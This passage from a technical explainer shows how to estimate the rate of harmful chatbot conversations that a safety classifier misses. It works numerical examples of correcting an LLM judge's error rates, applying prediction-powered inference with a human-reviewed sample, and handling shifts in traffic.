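Comparing two systems requires extra care because a judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose a judge flags 10% of the replies from each of two chatbots and has a specificity of 95% on both. If its sensitivity is 90% on the first chatbot's replies, the corrected rate of harm is 5.9%. If the second chatbot phrases harmful advice more subtly and sensitivity falls to 60%, the corrected rate is 9.1%. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends justifying any use of one set of error rates for several models. It also recommends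 reporting intervals for the judge's own error rates and stating which kinds of randomness each interval covers.

### Combining a judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's verdicts on everything and people's verdicts on a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method and proved that its intervals are valid whatever the quality of the model. In its simplest form,

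estimate = model's average over all items + average of (human − model) in the sample.

The second term estimates the judge model's bias and removes it. Suppose the judge reads the 998,000 unflagged conversations and calls 1,500 of them harmful. People read a random 10,000 of the same conversations and find ten harmful. The judge flagged 12 of that sample, including eight of those ten. It therefore overcounted by two in 10,000, or about 200 conversations in the whole set. Subtracting these from 1,500 leaves an estimate of about 1,300 missed cases.

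The human-reviewed sample alone would have given an estimate of 998. The combined estimate is higher because the judge flagged 12 conversations in the sample, fewer than the 15 expected from its overall rate, which suggests that the sample contained slightly less harm than the rest of the traffic. The combined estimate also has a smaller margin of error, about ±480 instead of ±620, which is the same reduction as reading two thirds more conversations. Both margins are rough because the sample contained only ten harmful conversations.

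A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. If the judge had flagged 30 of the 10,000, again including eight of the ten harmful ones, the margin would grow to about ±960. To reduce the judge's influence, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight λ in both terms. At λ = 0 the method uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the simple form above. For the poor judge the best weight is about 0.27, which reduces the margin to about ±550. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so a bad choice of λ only makes it less precise.

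Developers can combine this method with score bands and give the judge a different weight in each band, for example when it is reliable near the threshold but useless for the lowest scores. Fisch and colleagues published this stratified version in 2024, and it is one of many extensions listed in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

None of this corrects errors in the human labels, which the method treats as the truth. When harm is rare, even careful reviewers can distort the estimate. Suppose a sample of 10,000 conversations contains about ten harmful ones. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless conversation in 1,000 harmful, they will add about ten false finds and double the estimated number of missed cases. A second reviewer can quickly check every find because there are so few. Checking for harm that the first reviewer overlooked takes much longer, since it means reading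 the rest of the sample again.

### When the traffic changes

Some changes in traffic don't require new reviews. If the number of conversations just below the threshold doubles and 6% of them are still harmful, the developer can multiply the old rate by the new count, which raises the estimate for that band from 480 to 960.

Reweighting fails when the rate of harm within a band changes. Suppose a new kind of scam adds 2,000 harmful conversations that both the classifier and the judge classify as harmless. They would increase the number of conversations in the lowest band by 0.2%, so nobody would notice them from the scores. The true number of missed cases would be around 3,000, but the old band rates would still give about 1,020. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give about 1,000 with the old error rates, and prediction-powered inference would give about 1,300 with the old human sample.

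A new random sample of 6,267 conversations from the lowest band would reveal the change, because about 15 would now be harmful, compared with one before. But a team that reviewed a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations over ten weeks would go from finding about one harmful conversation a week to finding three, and it could need several weeks to distinguish the increase from chance. Developers can shorten the delay by sampling more heavily after a new model release or a wave of account bans, when users' behaviour is most likely to change.

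They can also send known harmful requests through the live system and count how many it catches. This measures recall directly, without reading anyone's conversations, but only for attacks the testers thought of. The method is unavailable for child abuse images in the United States because, as OpenAI points out, the law forbids testing AI models with such material, including simulated images.
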